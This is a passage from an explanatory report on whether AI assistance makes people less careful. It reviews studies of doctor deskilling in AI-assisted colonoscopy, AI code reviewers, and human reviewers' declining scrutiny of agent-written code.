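With the AI on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies (186 of 734), slightly more than without it but fewer than the 28.4% before they started using AI. If doctors had become worse only at working without AI, detection with AI should have been at least as good as before. Perhaps they also searched less carefully with the AI on, and the AI only partly made up for it. Something unrelated to AI may also have lowered detection both with and without it. The gap between 25.3% and 28.4% is also small enough to be due to chance.

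One possible cause is a change in the clinics' work. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the clinics could take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of diagnostic colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggested in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that doctors may have been tired or short of time. But their total workload may have grown much less than the number of diagnostic colonoscopies, because the extra patients partly replaced people who would have come for screening.

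The later patients may also have had fewer adenomas. They were slightly younger, and doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over but 14.8% of those under 60. However, more of the later patients were men, who tend to have more adenomas. Adjusting for these differences barely changed the odds ratio, which was 0.70 without adjustment, but the reason for the colonoscopy was not recorded in 37% of cases, so the groups may have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for.

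Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, also pointed out that the study had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. If doctors had started to hurry, whether because of the AI or the waiting list, the study's data would not show it.

Chance is a less convincing explanation. For all 19 doctors together, chance alone would produce a gap this large only about one time in 100. Chance is a good reason to ignore the figures for individual doctors, who averaged fewer than 100 colonoscopies each. Rajiv Bhuta, a gastroenterologist in Philadelphia, told GI & Hepatology News that his own detection rate might vary by 8% or more by chance in so few procedures.

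Osmani also doubted that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that they had only changed their habits. The difference matters because doctors could stop waiting for the AI's boxes fairly quickly, but would need practice to rebuild a lost skill. Either change would lower detection without AI, so the Polish figures can't show which one occurred.

In a letter to the journal under the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) proposed a more benign interpretation, skill reallocation. Doctors who can rely on AI to spot polyps may practise spotting them less and put more effort into exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding which polyps matter. This is harmful only if hospitals let doctors lose skills they still need when the AI is absent or wrong. The interpretation is plausible, but the study did not measure whether doctors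 had improved at anything else.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and their colleague Yuichi Mori replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses and called for trials to test whether the effect was real. *Augmentation or erosion?* found no other direct evidence that AI had deskilled clinicians.

### Later studies of colonoscopy without AI

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, because this does not require a laboratory to confirm that the polyp is an adenoma.

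| Doctors | Detection before AI | Detection without AI afterwards | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 22.4% | 0.69 (0.53–0.89) |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76–1.12) |
| Norway, less experienced | 31.9% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79–1.34) |

The less experienced doctors appeared to improve largely because three of the seven, who had been among the group's weaker detectors, did 25 colonoscopies or fewer in the last phase. The odds ratio, which accounts for this, shows almost no change.

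The Norwegian results make a fall as large as the Polish estimate unlikely in that setting. But the confidence intervals for experienced doctors overlap, so a smaller fall, with an odds ratio of about 0.8, is compatible with both studies. The Norwegian measure could also miss a decline in how often doctors find very small polyps.

Another difference is that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may disappear after doctors stop using AI. It is also possible that the experienced Norwegians never relied on the AI much. Their detection rate did not improve while it was on (26.7%, compared with 28.3% before), whereas the less experienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5%.

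A Japanese hospital installed AI in half of its colonoscopy rooms and tracked adenoma detection for three years. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) found that detection without AI did not decline. Doctors who started with high detection rates improved, and the others stayed about the same. Pedersen and colleagues caution that doctors may improve over three years anyway, which could hide some deskilling.

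Trainees could be more vulnerable, since they may never learn to search without the AI's boxes. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) describes an editorial warning that AI could hide a trainee's lack of skill until the AI is taken away. The little evidence available is more encouraging. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI did better in their later colonoscopies than those trained conventionally, but the study included only six doctors.

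### Detection while the AI is on

The evidence that AI helps doctors while they use it is much stronger. Zhou cites a meta-analysis of 44 randomised trials with more than 36,000 patients, in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of colonoscopies with AI and 36.7% without.

Mori, quoted in The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists*, suggested that trials comparing colonoscopy with and without AI may exaggerate its benefit. If doctors use AI for some patients and become less careful with the rest, the AI group will look better partly because the comparison group has become worse. In the Polish data, AI appears to raise detection from 22.4% to 25.3% if we count only colonoscopies done after it was introduced, but detection before then was higher than 25.3%. Zhou replied that nobody can tell how much this affected earlier trials without checking whether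 the doctors in each comparison group had also been using AI.

A US study largely avoided the problem by assigning AI to whole hospitals. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) compared 42 randomly selected veterans' facilities that received AI with 97 that did not. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the facilities with AI and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others. AI therefore seems to help, though less than the trials suggest. The figures include colonoscopies in which doctors left the AI off, so any harm to those would already have reduced the measured benefit. But the researchers did not know which colonoscopies these were, so they could not tell whether doctors had lost skill.

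Finding more adenomas may not prevent many cancers. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a 2026 review, notes that many of the extra ones are tiny and that no randomised trial has yet shown fewer cancers or deaths. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese study, suggests that boxes around trivial polyps may distract doctors from dangerous ones. Doctors in that study found more than twice as many invasive cancers per patient without AI as with it. However, the hospital did not assign patients at random, and *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*, in GI & Hepatology News, reports no significant difference in cancer detection in the much larger US study.

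### Where doctors look

Detection rates do not show how carefully doctors search while the AI is on. Troya, Fitting and colleagues (2022) studied how people search in *The influence of computer-aided polyp detection systems on reaction time*. They tracked the eyes of 21 participants, including both novices and experienced staff, as they watched 29 short colonoscopy videos, once with AI boxes and once without.

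With the AI's boxes on screen, people's eyes travelled about 6% less, and about 11% less in videos that contained no polyp. The researchers suspected that people were waiting for a box to appear. They still found a median of 16 out of 17 polyps, the same as without the boxes. The AI typically marked a polyp after 1.2 seconds, but people took about 2.9 seconds to respond with or without its help. They also mistook normal bowel wall for a polyp more often with the boxes, in a median of six videos instead of four.

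Where doctors look affects what they find. In a randomised trial described in GI & Hepatology News' *Peripheral gaze guidance improves adenoma detection rate*, doctors whose gaze was guided towards the edges of the screen found adenomas in 53.3% of colonoscopies, compared with 39.2% without guidance. If AI boxes instead narrow a doctor's search, the doctor may miss polyps that the AI fails to mark. Less eye movement could also mean a more efficient search, however.

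The AI and the doctor may also have trouble detecting the same polyps. In Troya's videos, four of the five polyps that the AI took longest to mark were also among the five that people took longest to find unaided. So the AI's boxes may appear late, or not at all, on the polyps that doctors most need help finding.

### Why the backup has to be switched off

As with the crash figures for emergency braking, better results with a backup do not show whether people are as careful as before. *Colorectal Cancer*, a 2026 review, cites a meta-analysis in which AI reduced the adenoma miss rate by 55%, so *k* × *b* is 0.45. The doctors may have searched as carefully as before while the AI caught 55% of what they missed, or they may have missed 50% more than before while the AI caught 70% of what they missed.

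A withdrawal test separates the two by switching the backup off and comparing people's performance with what it was before they had the backup. This removes *b* and leaves only *k*, the change in the person. Suppose that 40 of every 100 Polish patients had an adenoma, and that AI caused the whole change in detection.

| Period | Patients per 100 whose adenomas doctors found | Patients per 100 whose adenomas doctors missed |
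|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 28.4 | 11.6 |
| After AI arrived, switched off | 22.4 | 17.6 |
| After AI arrived, switched on | 25.3 | 14.7 |

On these assumptions, *k* is about 1.5 and *b* is about 0.84, so the AI offsets only part of the harm it has caused. A study begun after the AI was introduced would compare only the last two rows, and the AI would appear to help.

Losing unaided skill may not matter much if a backup is always available and works well. Jason Dominitz, who led the US study, compared colonoscopy AI to blind-spot indicators in cars, which may make drivers dependent but also prevent accidents. But software can fail, and doctors still need their own skill to find polyps the AI misses. The US study found no improvement in detecting sessile serrated lesions, flat growths that can also lead to cancer.

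A good result in a withdrawal test would not prove that doctors search carefully while the AI is on, because they know when it is off and may concentrate harder then. Skitka's students did not know when their aid would fail to prompt them, so their misses showed how little they checked while relying on it. Researchers could get similar evidence in colonoscopy by recording where doctors look during real procedures, or by hiding some of the AI's boxes in a simulation without warning.

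Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals regularly schedule work or simulations with the AI off, and record detection with and without AI separately. The sessions without AI would keep doctors in practice, and the separate records would show whether their unaided detection was falling. To know how much it had already fallen, a hospital would also need figures from before it introduced AI.

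## AI reviewing code that people wrote

A software team can have an AI comment before, during or after a person's review, because code doesn't change while someone reads it, whereas an AI that marks polyps has to work while the doctor is searching. The timing affects whether the AI or the person searches for faults, and which one only checks the other's findings.

### How code review works

Programmers who share a project usually work on separate copies. To merge changes into the shared version, a programmer opens a proposal called a pull request. A web page shows the lines the author wants to delete and add. One or more colleagues read them, attach comments to particular lines and ask for corrections. When the reviewers are satisfied, they approve the change and someone merges it.

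Code review is already a backup. Automated tests check the program's results in certain cases, and the reviewer looks for mistakes that the author and the tests have missed. For example, code that should convert numbers to hexadecimal (base 16) might use base 8 instead, and the tests will not catch this if none of them covers hexadecimal conversion. Reviewers also object to code that works but will be hard to understand or change later, and they learn about parts of the software they did not write.

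An AI reviewer is a language model that reads a proposed code change and writes the same kinds of comments as a human reviewer. If a person wrote the code, the arrangement is human-primary for the writing. But finding faults is a separate task that the AI shares with the human reviewer, and either can take the lead.

### Before, during or after the human review

Many teams have an AI comment on a change before a colleague reviews it, so that the author can fix problems first. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company, who rated an early check by the author or an AI as the most helpful way to deal with the growing burden of reviews.

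When AI checks the code first, the human reviewer sees code with fewer faults. This may leave more time for larger questions, and 71% of the developers said their reviews had shifted towards matters such as design and intent. But any faults that remain are rarer and so easier to miss, as in luggage screening and mammograms.

The AI can also draft a review for the human reviewer to edit. Of the developers who described how they used AI for reviewing, 46% had it generate comments and then chose which ones to post. Alternatively, the AI can wait until the reviewer has finished and then list anything else it has found, much as the safety net does in German breast screening.

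Some companies let AI replace the human reviewer for certain code changes. At Meta, a system called RADAR approves changes that it rates as low-risk. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) reports that engineers later undid these changes a third as often as other changes. Since Meta selected these changes for their low risk, the lower rate does not show that the AI reviews code better than a person would.

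### Starting from an AI draft

In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) tested how starting from a draft review affects reviewers. They planted 48 faults in 12 short programs, including one involving hexadecimal numbers. Some faults made the program work incorrectly, but most made the code harder to read or maintain.

The researchers compared 72 reviews by 29 developers, all but one of whom were working professionals. The developers had no help in a third of the reviews and received a draft review by OpenAI's GPT-4 in another third. For the rest, the researchers prepared a draft that listed every planted fault and told the developers that an AI had produced it.

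| | No draft | GPT-4 draft | Complete draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted faults listed in the draft (mean) | – | 42% | 100% |
| Planted faults in the final review (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Problems of any kind in the final review (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Different lines that developers commented on, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Time per review (mean) | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |

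On average, developers kept 89% of the points in the GPT-4 draft. They reported more problems than unaided developers did, but the additional ones were mostly minor, and they found no more of the planted faults. Their comments clustered on the lines the draft had pointed out and covered a narrower range of lines than unaided developers' comments did. The draft did not make them more confident or save them time. Their reviews took longer, which could be due to chance, but they did have to read the draft and check it against the code.

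A developer who starts from an AI's draft review can check each of its points and stop at the end of the list, instead of considering what might be wrong with each part of the program. Checking the list will not reveal faults that the AI missed. This is another case of Wiener's primary-secondary task inversion, with the AI as the primary reviewer and the person as its backup.

Developers were a weak backup for GPT-4 here. GPT-4 missed 58 of every 100 planted faults. If the developers it assisted kept the 42 it found and ended up with 50, they found only 8 of the 58 it missed, or about 14%. Unaided developers found half of all the faults. The 14% is rough because it combines a mean with a median and because the faults GPT-4 missed may have been harder than average.

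Developers probably searched less hard when they had GPT-4's draft. If they had searched as hard as ever, and GPT-4 had found only faults they would have found anyway, each developer must have been able to find everything in the draft alone. That is unlikely, because unaided developers typically found only half of the faults. The narrower range of lines also suggests that they searched less widely.

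Seeing someone else's comments first does not always narrow a reviewer's search. Tufano and colleagues cite an experiment by Spadini and colleagues with 85 participants, in which existing review comments helped people notice certain types of bug they would otherwise have overlooked. The GPT-4 experiment was small, with 24 reviews in each group, and used short programs the developers had never seen. People who review changes to software they know well may rely less on a draft review.

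In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance*, Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues (2025) tested two kinds of AI assistance at the Swedish company WirelessCar. Ten developers each reviewed two real pull requests. For one, the AI began by summarising the change and pointing out possible concerns. For the other, it only answered the developer's questions, so that its hints would not steer the developer's search.

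The developers generally preferred the AI's comments up front, especially for large changes and unfamiliar code. The trial measured their preferences but not how many faults they found. Reviewers are also least likely to notice what the AI has left out when the code is unfamiliar, so the early comments they want there may be the most likely to mislead them. But an AI that waits for questions cannot help with a mistake nobody suspects, which was a weakness of Penda's first version of AI Consult.

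Tufano and colleagues recommended showing the AI's comments only after the reviewer has finished, though they did not test this.

### How much two reviewers miss together

The experiment's detection rates give a rough idea of how much such a safety net could help. Here an error is a fault that the reviewer overlooks. A person working alone misses 50% of the faults, so *p* is 0.5. GPT-4 misses 58%, so *b* is 0.58 if its misses are independent of the person's. Together they would miss 0.5 × 0.58, or 29%, and find 71 faults in 100 instead of 50. This assumes that the person searches as carefully as when working alone and accepts every correct comment.

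The pair will find fewer faults if their misses overlap.

| Overlap between misses | Faults the person misses, out of 100 | Of those, faults the AI also misses | Faults the pair finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond chance | 50 | 29 | 71 |
| Partial | 50 | 38 | 62 |
| Complete | 50 | 50 | 50 |

GPT-4 misses 58 of the 100 faults in every row. In the middle row, it misses 38 of the faults the person missed and 20 of those the person found, so *b* is 0.76. In the last row, it finds only faults the person already found, so the second review adds nothing.

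The experiment's averages do not show which row is closest to the truth, but real pull requests offer some evidence. In *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review*, Crupi, Tufano and Bavota (2026) collected 447 comments in which human reviewers had asked for an improvement, then had GPT-4 Turbo, an old model by 2026, review the same code. It made the same point as the human reviewer in 45 cases (10%), or 103 cases (23%) if partial matches count.

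The AI also made 1,189 comments that matched nothing the human reviewers had written. The researchers examined a sample of 292 and felt able to judge 269. Of these, 43% raised a meaningful problem and 25% did not. The other 32% were too general to be much use, such as requests to double-check the change.

One of the meaningful comments concerned Certbot, a program that manages security certificates for websites. New code was supposed to shorten two lists of website names if they grew too long, but it saved the shortened second list in place of the first, so the first list was lost and the second stayed too long. The AI pointed out the mistake, which the human reviewers had missed.

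The AI found 10% of the problems that people found, but its value as a backup depends on how many problems it can find that people missed. Nobody knows how many problems people missed.

Of the 447 human comments, 266 suggested tidying or restructuring code without changing what it did. These are matters of judgement, and two competent people might make quite different suggestions, so the low overlap does not show that people and AI tend to miss different serious faults.

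Human reviewers do more than find problems. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI comments in 300 open-source projects. More than 95% of the AI's comments pointed out defects or suggested improvements. Human reviewers also asked programmers why they had done something, discussed tests and explained how things worked. A team that lets AI do most of its reviewing may therefore lose some shared knowledge of its software, even if it finds as many faults as before.

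### Newer AI reviewers

In both of those studies of GPT-4 models, the AI received code as text and could only comment on it. GPT-4 Turbo did worse when Crupi and colleagues gave it more of the surrounding code, matching only 4% of the human comments and approving 56% of the pull requests without raising any problem. Newer AI reviewers can open other files and run the program to check suspected problems.

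In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) gave AI code reviewers 90 proposed fixes to Django, a framework for building websites. All the fixes had passed the usual tests, but 55 were wrong by a stricter standard. At its default setting, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 29 of the 55 wrong fixes (53%) and 2 of the 35 correct ones (6%). Each review cost about nine cents. At a lower effort setting, the model rejected only a third of the wrong fixes.

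The 53% is not directly comparable with GPT-4's 42%, because these faults had already got past a set of tests. AI had also written the fixes, and people may make different mistakes. Some of the 55 may not have been wrong, since in 32 cases the original request may not have required what the stricter tests checked. Two of the three researchers work for a company whose product uses AI to approve or reject changes, but they concluded that none of the settings they tried was a strong safeguard.

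Even a 6% false alarm rate can be a nuisance when most code is correct. If two in every 100 changes were wrong, an AI with these rates would reject about one of them, along with between five and six correct changes.

A second review by the same AI may add little. Opus reached the same verdict every time when Shen and colleagues repeated 20 of its reviews. In a separate check, three Claude models each reviewed three other fixes at three levels of effort. They accepted every fix every time, although two were wrong. Related models seem to miss many of the same errors. Even so, more than half of the developers Newman and colleagues asked had used several passes or several AI reviewers on one change, or had seen others do so. Some interviewees said the additional reviews sometimes found the same problems.

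The order of review matters less as AI reviewers improve. Suppose an AI's draft review lists 80% of the faults and the person still finds only 14% of the rest, so the final review contains about 83%. If the person reviewed the code first and the same AI commented afterward, the pair would find 90%, assuming they miss faults independently. Having the person go first is still better, but only by 7 percentage points, compared with 21 for GPT-4.

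### AI reviewers in everyday use

Estimates of how often developers act on AI comments range from about 17% to 74%, mainly because researchers count different things. Zhong and colleagues used a strict measure, counting a suggestion only if its code ended up in the software. By that measure, developers adopted 16.6% of AI suggestions and 56.5% of human ones.

*Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) examined how developers replied to CodeRabbit, a widely used AI reviewer. Developers answered fewer than one comment in ten. Of the comments they answered, they accepted 36.4% and rejected 56.3%, and the rest led to discussion. Some unanswered comments may still have led to corrections, and developers may have ignored the others.

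The highest figures come from counting discussions marked as resolved. Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, classified 71% of comments by three AI reviewers as useful, using a measure based mainly on whether the discussion was marked as resolved. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) cites a report by the appliance maker Beko that developers resolved 73.8% of automated comments, but argues that closing a discussion does not prove that anyone fixed the fault. A developer may also close a discussion because the comment was wrong.

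False alarms seem to be common in practice. Developers rejected 35.8% of CodeRabbit's comments about functional defects as invalid, again counting only the comments they answered. The 6% figure for Opus is much lower, but it is a share of correct changes rather than of comments. The CodeRabbit data end in September 2025, and developers had been accepting a growing share of its comments.

As in the Kenyan clinics, people do not always act on the AI's comments. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 45% of developers said code authors failed to engage with AI comments at least half the time. One reason may be that early AI reviewers produced many unhelpful comments. One developer expected colleagues to keep ignoring the company's review bot because its first versions had been "noisy".

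AI that helps the author can also create work for the reviewer. In late 2024, Meta ran a randomised trial of an AI that drafted corrections in response to reviewers' comments. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) reports that reviewers felt responsible for checking these drafts as well as the author's code. Review time rose by 3%. The increase could be due to chance, but Meta responded by hiding the drafts from reviewers unless they chose to look.

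None of these figures measures how many faults AI reviewers catch before release. A company could find out by having AI review a random half of its pull requests and counting the faults found later in each half, much as the Swedish screening trial counted interval cancers. In the survey, 78% of developers said that AI had improved the quality of their reviews and 4% said that it had made them worse. But 54% also said that the AI's comments missed important problems at least half of the time.

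### Whether authors and reviewers become less careful

In the experiment with GPT-4 drafts, reviewers searched less widely only when they started from a draft. Evidence from everyday work is less direct. In the survey, 46% of developers said that, after relying on AI, they worried at least half of the time that their own review had been insufficient.

Human reviewers are also leaving fewer comments on pull requests written without AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that by June 2026 they made fewer than half as many comments per thousand changed lines as in early 2024, although they still reviewed about 80% of these pull requests.

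Reviewers may have become less careful, they may have too much code to read, or they may leave minor points to an AI reviewer that has already raised them. The figures do not isolate the effect of AI reviewers, so they cannot show which explanation is right.

None of these studies measured whether programmers make more mistakes when they know that an AI will check their code. If an AI comments on nearly every pull request, programmers might wait for it to catch their mistakes, as pilots waited for the altitude chime. But they might also learn from its frequent corrections, since Penda's clinical officers triggered fewer red alerts as they got used to AI Consult.

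If an AI catches 53% of wrong changes and authors act on all of its correct comments, the authors would have to make slightly more than twice as many mistakes to cancel the benefit. If they act on only half of those comments, about 36% more mistakes would cancel it.

A company could measure how authors' work changes when they expect an AI to review it. It could randomly choose pull requests for AI review, tell authors in advance which ones were chosen, and compare the number of faults in the first submissions of the two groups. To test reviewers, it could plant known faults in code with and without AI comments, much as airport security tests screeners with fictitious weapons, and remove the faults before anyone merges the code.

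## People reviewing code that AI wrote

When an AI agent writes code and a person reviews it, the human is backing up the automation. The agent edits files and runs programs until it has something to submit, and the person then reads the result in the same interface as any other pull request. But the reviewer has far more code to read, and there may be nobody who can explain it.

### How much code AI writes

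JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026) reports on a survey, conducted between May and July 2026, of more than 15,000 professional developers. On average, they said agents had written about 47% of their code in the previous month. They had written about 38% themselves with some AI help and 27% without any. The figures add up to more than 100% because developers chose from ranges. About 22% said agents had written more than four-fifths of their code.

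AI companies report higher shares. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 25% in 2024, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026). At Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged as of May 2026, up from a few per cent in February 2025, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Fraga (2026) reported in *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz* that by October Pichai no longer considered the share a useful measure. Google now tracks productivity and quality instead.

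These shares do not show how much of the code people read. Pichai said engineers approve Google's AI-generated code, but they can approve code without reading it closely. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* quotes Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote in 2026, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

### What changes for the reviewer

The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 56% of developers said it had become harder to keep up with reviews since AI-assisted coding began, and 22% said it had become easier. Developers also reported a change in overly large pull requests, which 60% saw more often than before and 13% saw less often.

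The reviewer may also have nobody who can explain the code. Forty-nine percent of the developers said that authors were now more often unable to explain or justify a change, while 26% said this happened less often. One reviewer described asking an author why they had not done something differently and being told, "AI just did this and I left it like that".

If an author submits an agent's code without reading it, the reviewer is the first person to consider it. This removes a check as well as a source of information, because someone who writes code by hand has to think about it while writing.

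However, the written explanations seem to have improved. Forty-seven percent of developers said that descriptions lacked necessary context less often than before, while 20% said this happened more often. An agent can describe what its code does even if nobody has considered whether the project needs that code.

In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) point out that a pull request can have a polished description and its own tests and still leave reviewers unsure how the code handles unusual cases or who will maintain it. The 239 practitioners they surveyed wanted a clear reason for the change, evidence that it worked and a person responsible for it, but mostly did not object to AI writing the code. Rahman and colleagues call the lack of these things "reviewability debt", because the reviewer has to make up for it.

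Reviewers used to decide how closely to read code partly by who had written it. An author's record is less informative when an agent did the work, and one developer told Newman and colleagues that every pull request now needed as much scrutiny as an intern's. Another described an AI-written fix that solved the original problem but broke the way almost everyone viewed their email. The team noticed this only after merging the fix.

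### Four hundred reviewers over seven months

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) investigated whether people check agents' code less carefully as they get used to it. They used public records from January to July 2025 on GitHub, a website that hosts software projects. They selected 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests by coding agents, and compared each person's earlier reviews with their later ones. The sample contained 11,429 reviews.

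| Measure | Earlier | Later | Periods compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | 30.1% | 36.8% | First and second half |
| Median time from submission to review | 3.9 hours | 13.5 hours | First and second half |
| Reviews that asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% | First and last tenth |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 | First and last tenth |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 | First and last tenth |

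Reviewers approved more and commented less: 52% of them became more approving and 28% became less so. Time to review also rose, but it includes the time a pull request spent waiting, so the rise does not mean that reviewers read more carefully. Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is a growing workload combined with habituation, meaning that reviewers put in less effort after many good experiences.

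Most reviews still ended without approval, so reviewers were not approving everything automatically. The typical reviewer also had only 17 reviews in the data, which left little time to form a habit.

### Whether the agents simply improved

Approval should rise if the code gets better, and developers updated all four main agents in the study during 2025. Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality directly, but they tested several explanations other than habituation.

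The paper first checks whether reviewers had become more lenient in general. In January, reviewers approved 30.7% of agents' pull requests and 37.8% of those written by people in the same projects. By June, the approval rate had risen to about 39% for agents and fallen to 29.1% for people. These opposite trends make general leniency unlikely, but they are what one would expect if agents had improved and people had not. People may also have started giving the easy jobs to agents and keeping the hard ones, which would lower approval of human code even if everyone worked as well as before.

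The agents' pull requests did not get smaller, so having less to read does not explain why reviewers approved more. The pull requests may have contained fewer mistakes, though.

Yu and colleagues also estimated, for each reviewer, whether approval depended more on the number of reviews done so far or on the date. Only experience seemed to matter, which counts against steady improvement in the agents. However, a reviewer's experience and the date always increase together, and about 17 reviews are too few to separate them reliably.

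Among reviewers who had worked with more than one agent, approval of each agent rose by a similar amount, between 8.7 and 9.8 percentage points for three of the four. Yu and colleagues take this as a sign that the reviewers had changed, since an improvement in one agent would not raise approval of the others. But all the agents may have improved at about the same time.

The main argument for habituation is that the reviewers whose approval rate rose most also cut their comments most, whereas someone who had merely learned to trust an agent would approve more but inspect just as carefully. But comments only record the problems a reviewer finds, so a reviewer who looks just as hard will also write fewer of them when the code is better.

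The same fall in comments could therefore mean that the code is safer or less safe. Suppose reviewers at first find half of the agents' mistakes and comment on each one they find. If agents start making 22% fewer mistakes and reviewers are as careful as before, the number of comments and the number of mistakes that get through both fall by 22%. If agents make as many mistakes as before but reviewers find only 39% of them, comments also fall by 22%, but 22% more mistakes get through.

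Reviewers may also have learned to use the agents better. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 40.1% of agents' pull requests, the developer who had asked for the code was the only person to examine it. Someone who reviews an agent's answers to their own requests learns which jobs it does well and how to describe them. Approval would then rise with experience, as Yu and colleagues found, even if the agent stayed the same and reviewers took as much care as before.

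The controls rule out general leniency fairly well, but they don't rule out an improvement in the agents' code. To test whether the code got better or review got less careful, researchers could give programmers a random mixture of agents' pull requests from January and July, with the dates removed, and compare how many faults they find in each month's code.

Agarwal and colleagues found a trend in the opposite direction in their own GitHub data. In mid-2025, more than half of the agents' merged pull requests had no human review. By early 2026 this share had fallen towards 14%, about the same as for code written by people. The two findings are compatible, because developers can review more of the agents' code while commenting less on each piece, and the periods hardly overlap. Agarwal and colleagues also warn that reasonable changes in method can reverse such trends. For example, agents' code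 gets either more or less independent review than human code, depending on whether the developer who asked for it counts as an independent reviewer.

### Where reviewers look

Unlike public records, an experiment can hold the quality of the code constant. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 professionals as they reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines each. Labels marked certain parts as generated by an AI tool and gave the date and the prompt (the instructions to the AI). In fact, people had written all the code before such tools were widely available. Other participants saw each labelled part without its label, so any difference had to come from the label.

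Participants looked at code for longer when it had the label. The difference was negligible for short, simple parts, but about 15 seconds, or 60%, for a complicated 25-line part.

Khojah and colleagues measured thoroughness by how far the eyes jumped from one resting point to the next, since people make shorter jumps when they read line by line than when they skim. The label did not affect the length of the jumps. Many participants said they had reviewed the AI code more thoroughly, but they had only spent longer on it.

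Some of the extra time may have come from using the prompt rather than from suspicion of AI. Fourteen participants said they used it, either as a requirement the code had to meet or as an explanation of what the code did. Those who treated it as a requirement looked back and forth between the prompt and the code. A prompt attached to human-written code might have added time too.

The files contained planted faults, but Khojah and colleagues did not count how many of them participants found, and they told participants that their performance would not be assessed. The experiment therefore shows that people do not start out careless about AI-written code, but it does not show that the extra time helps them catch more mistakes.

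### First impressions and habits

These results do not contradict those of Yu and colleagues. The experiment measured how people react to an AI label during one hour, while the GitHub records cover months of working with the same agents. Khojah and colleagues invented the AI tool so that nobody would have used it before, but this also removed the long run of good results that would make a reviewer relax. Participants also had no other pull requests waiting, and they knew that a device was tracking their eyes.

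Yu and colleagues' figures for January also suggest that reviewers were wary at first, since they approved agents' pull requests less often than human ones. Both studies are consistent with reviewers becoming less cautious, either because they gained experience or because the agents became more reliable.

Complacency set in much sooner in Parasuraman's flight experiment, but those participants had other tasks competing for their attention. A programmer with ten minutes to review one file has no competing tasks until the next pull requests arrive.

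Researchers could test the explanation by repeating the eye-tracking sessions with the same people after they have reviewed one agent's code for six months, and counting how many planted faults they find each time. The faults would be equally difficult in both sessions, so if people found fewer the second time, it could not be because the agent had improved.

### Falling review in AI research projects

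*Comprehension Audits* examined pull requests to open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. By the second quarter of 2026, regular contributors were submitting a median of 183% more code than in early 2024. At least 17% of pull requests showed traces of AI use, and the true share is probably higher because many authors leave no trace.

Human reviewers' comments per thousand changed lines fell to 36% of the early 2024 rate for pull requests with traces of AI, and to 46% for the others. Reviewers could still be writing as many comments overall as before. If that number stayed the same while the amount of code rose by 183%, the rate would fall to about 35% of its earlier level. This comparison is rough, because 183% is the median for regular contributors and not the growth in all code. But it suggests that much of the fall could come from reviewers spreading the same effort over nearly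 three times as much code, which would still mean less attention for each line.

Reviewers also seemed to skip AI-assisted pull requests more often. Their review rate was typically about eight percentage points lower than that of other pull requests, but the gap disappeared when the researchers weighted every contributor equally instead of every pull request.

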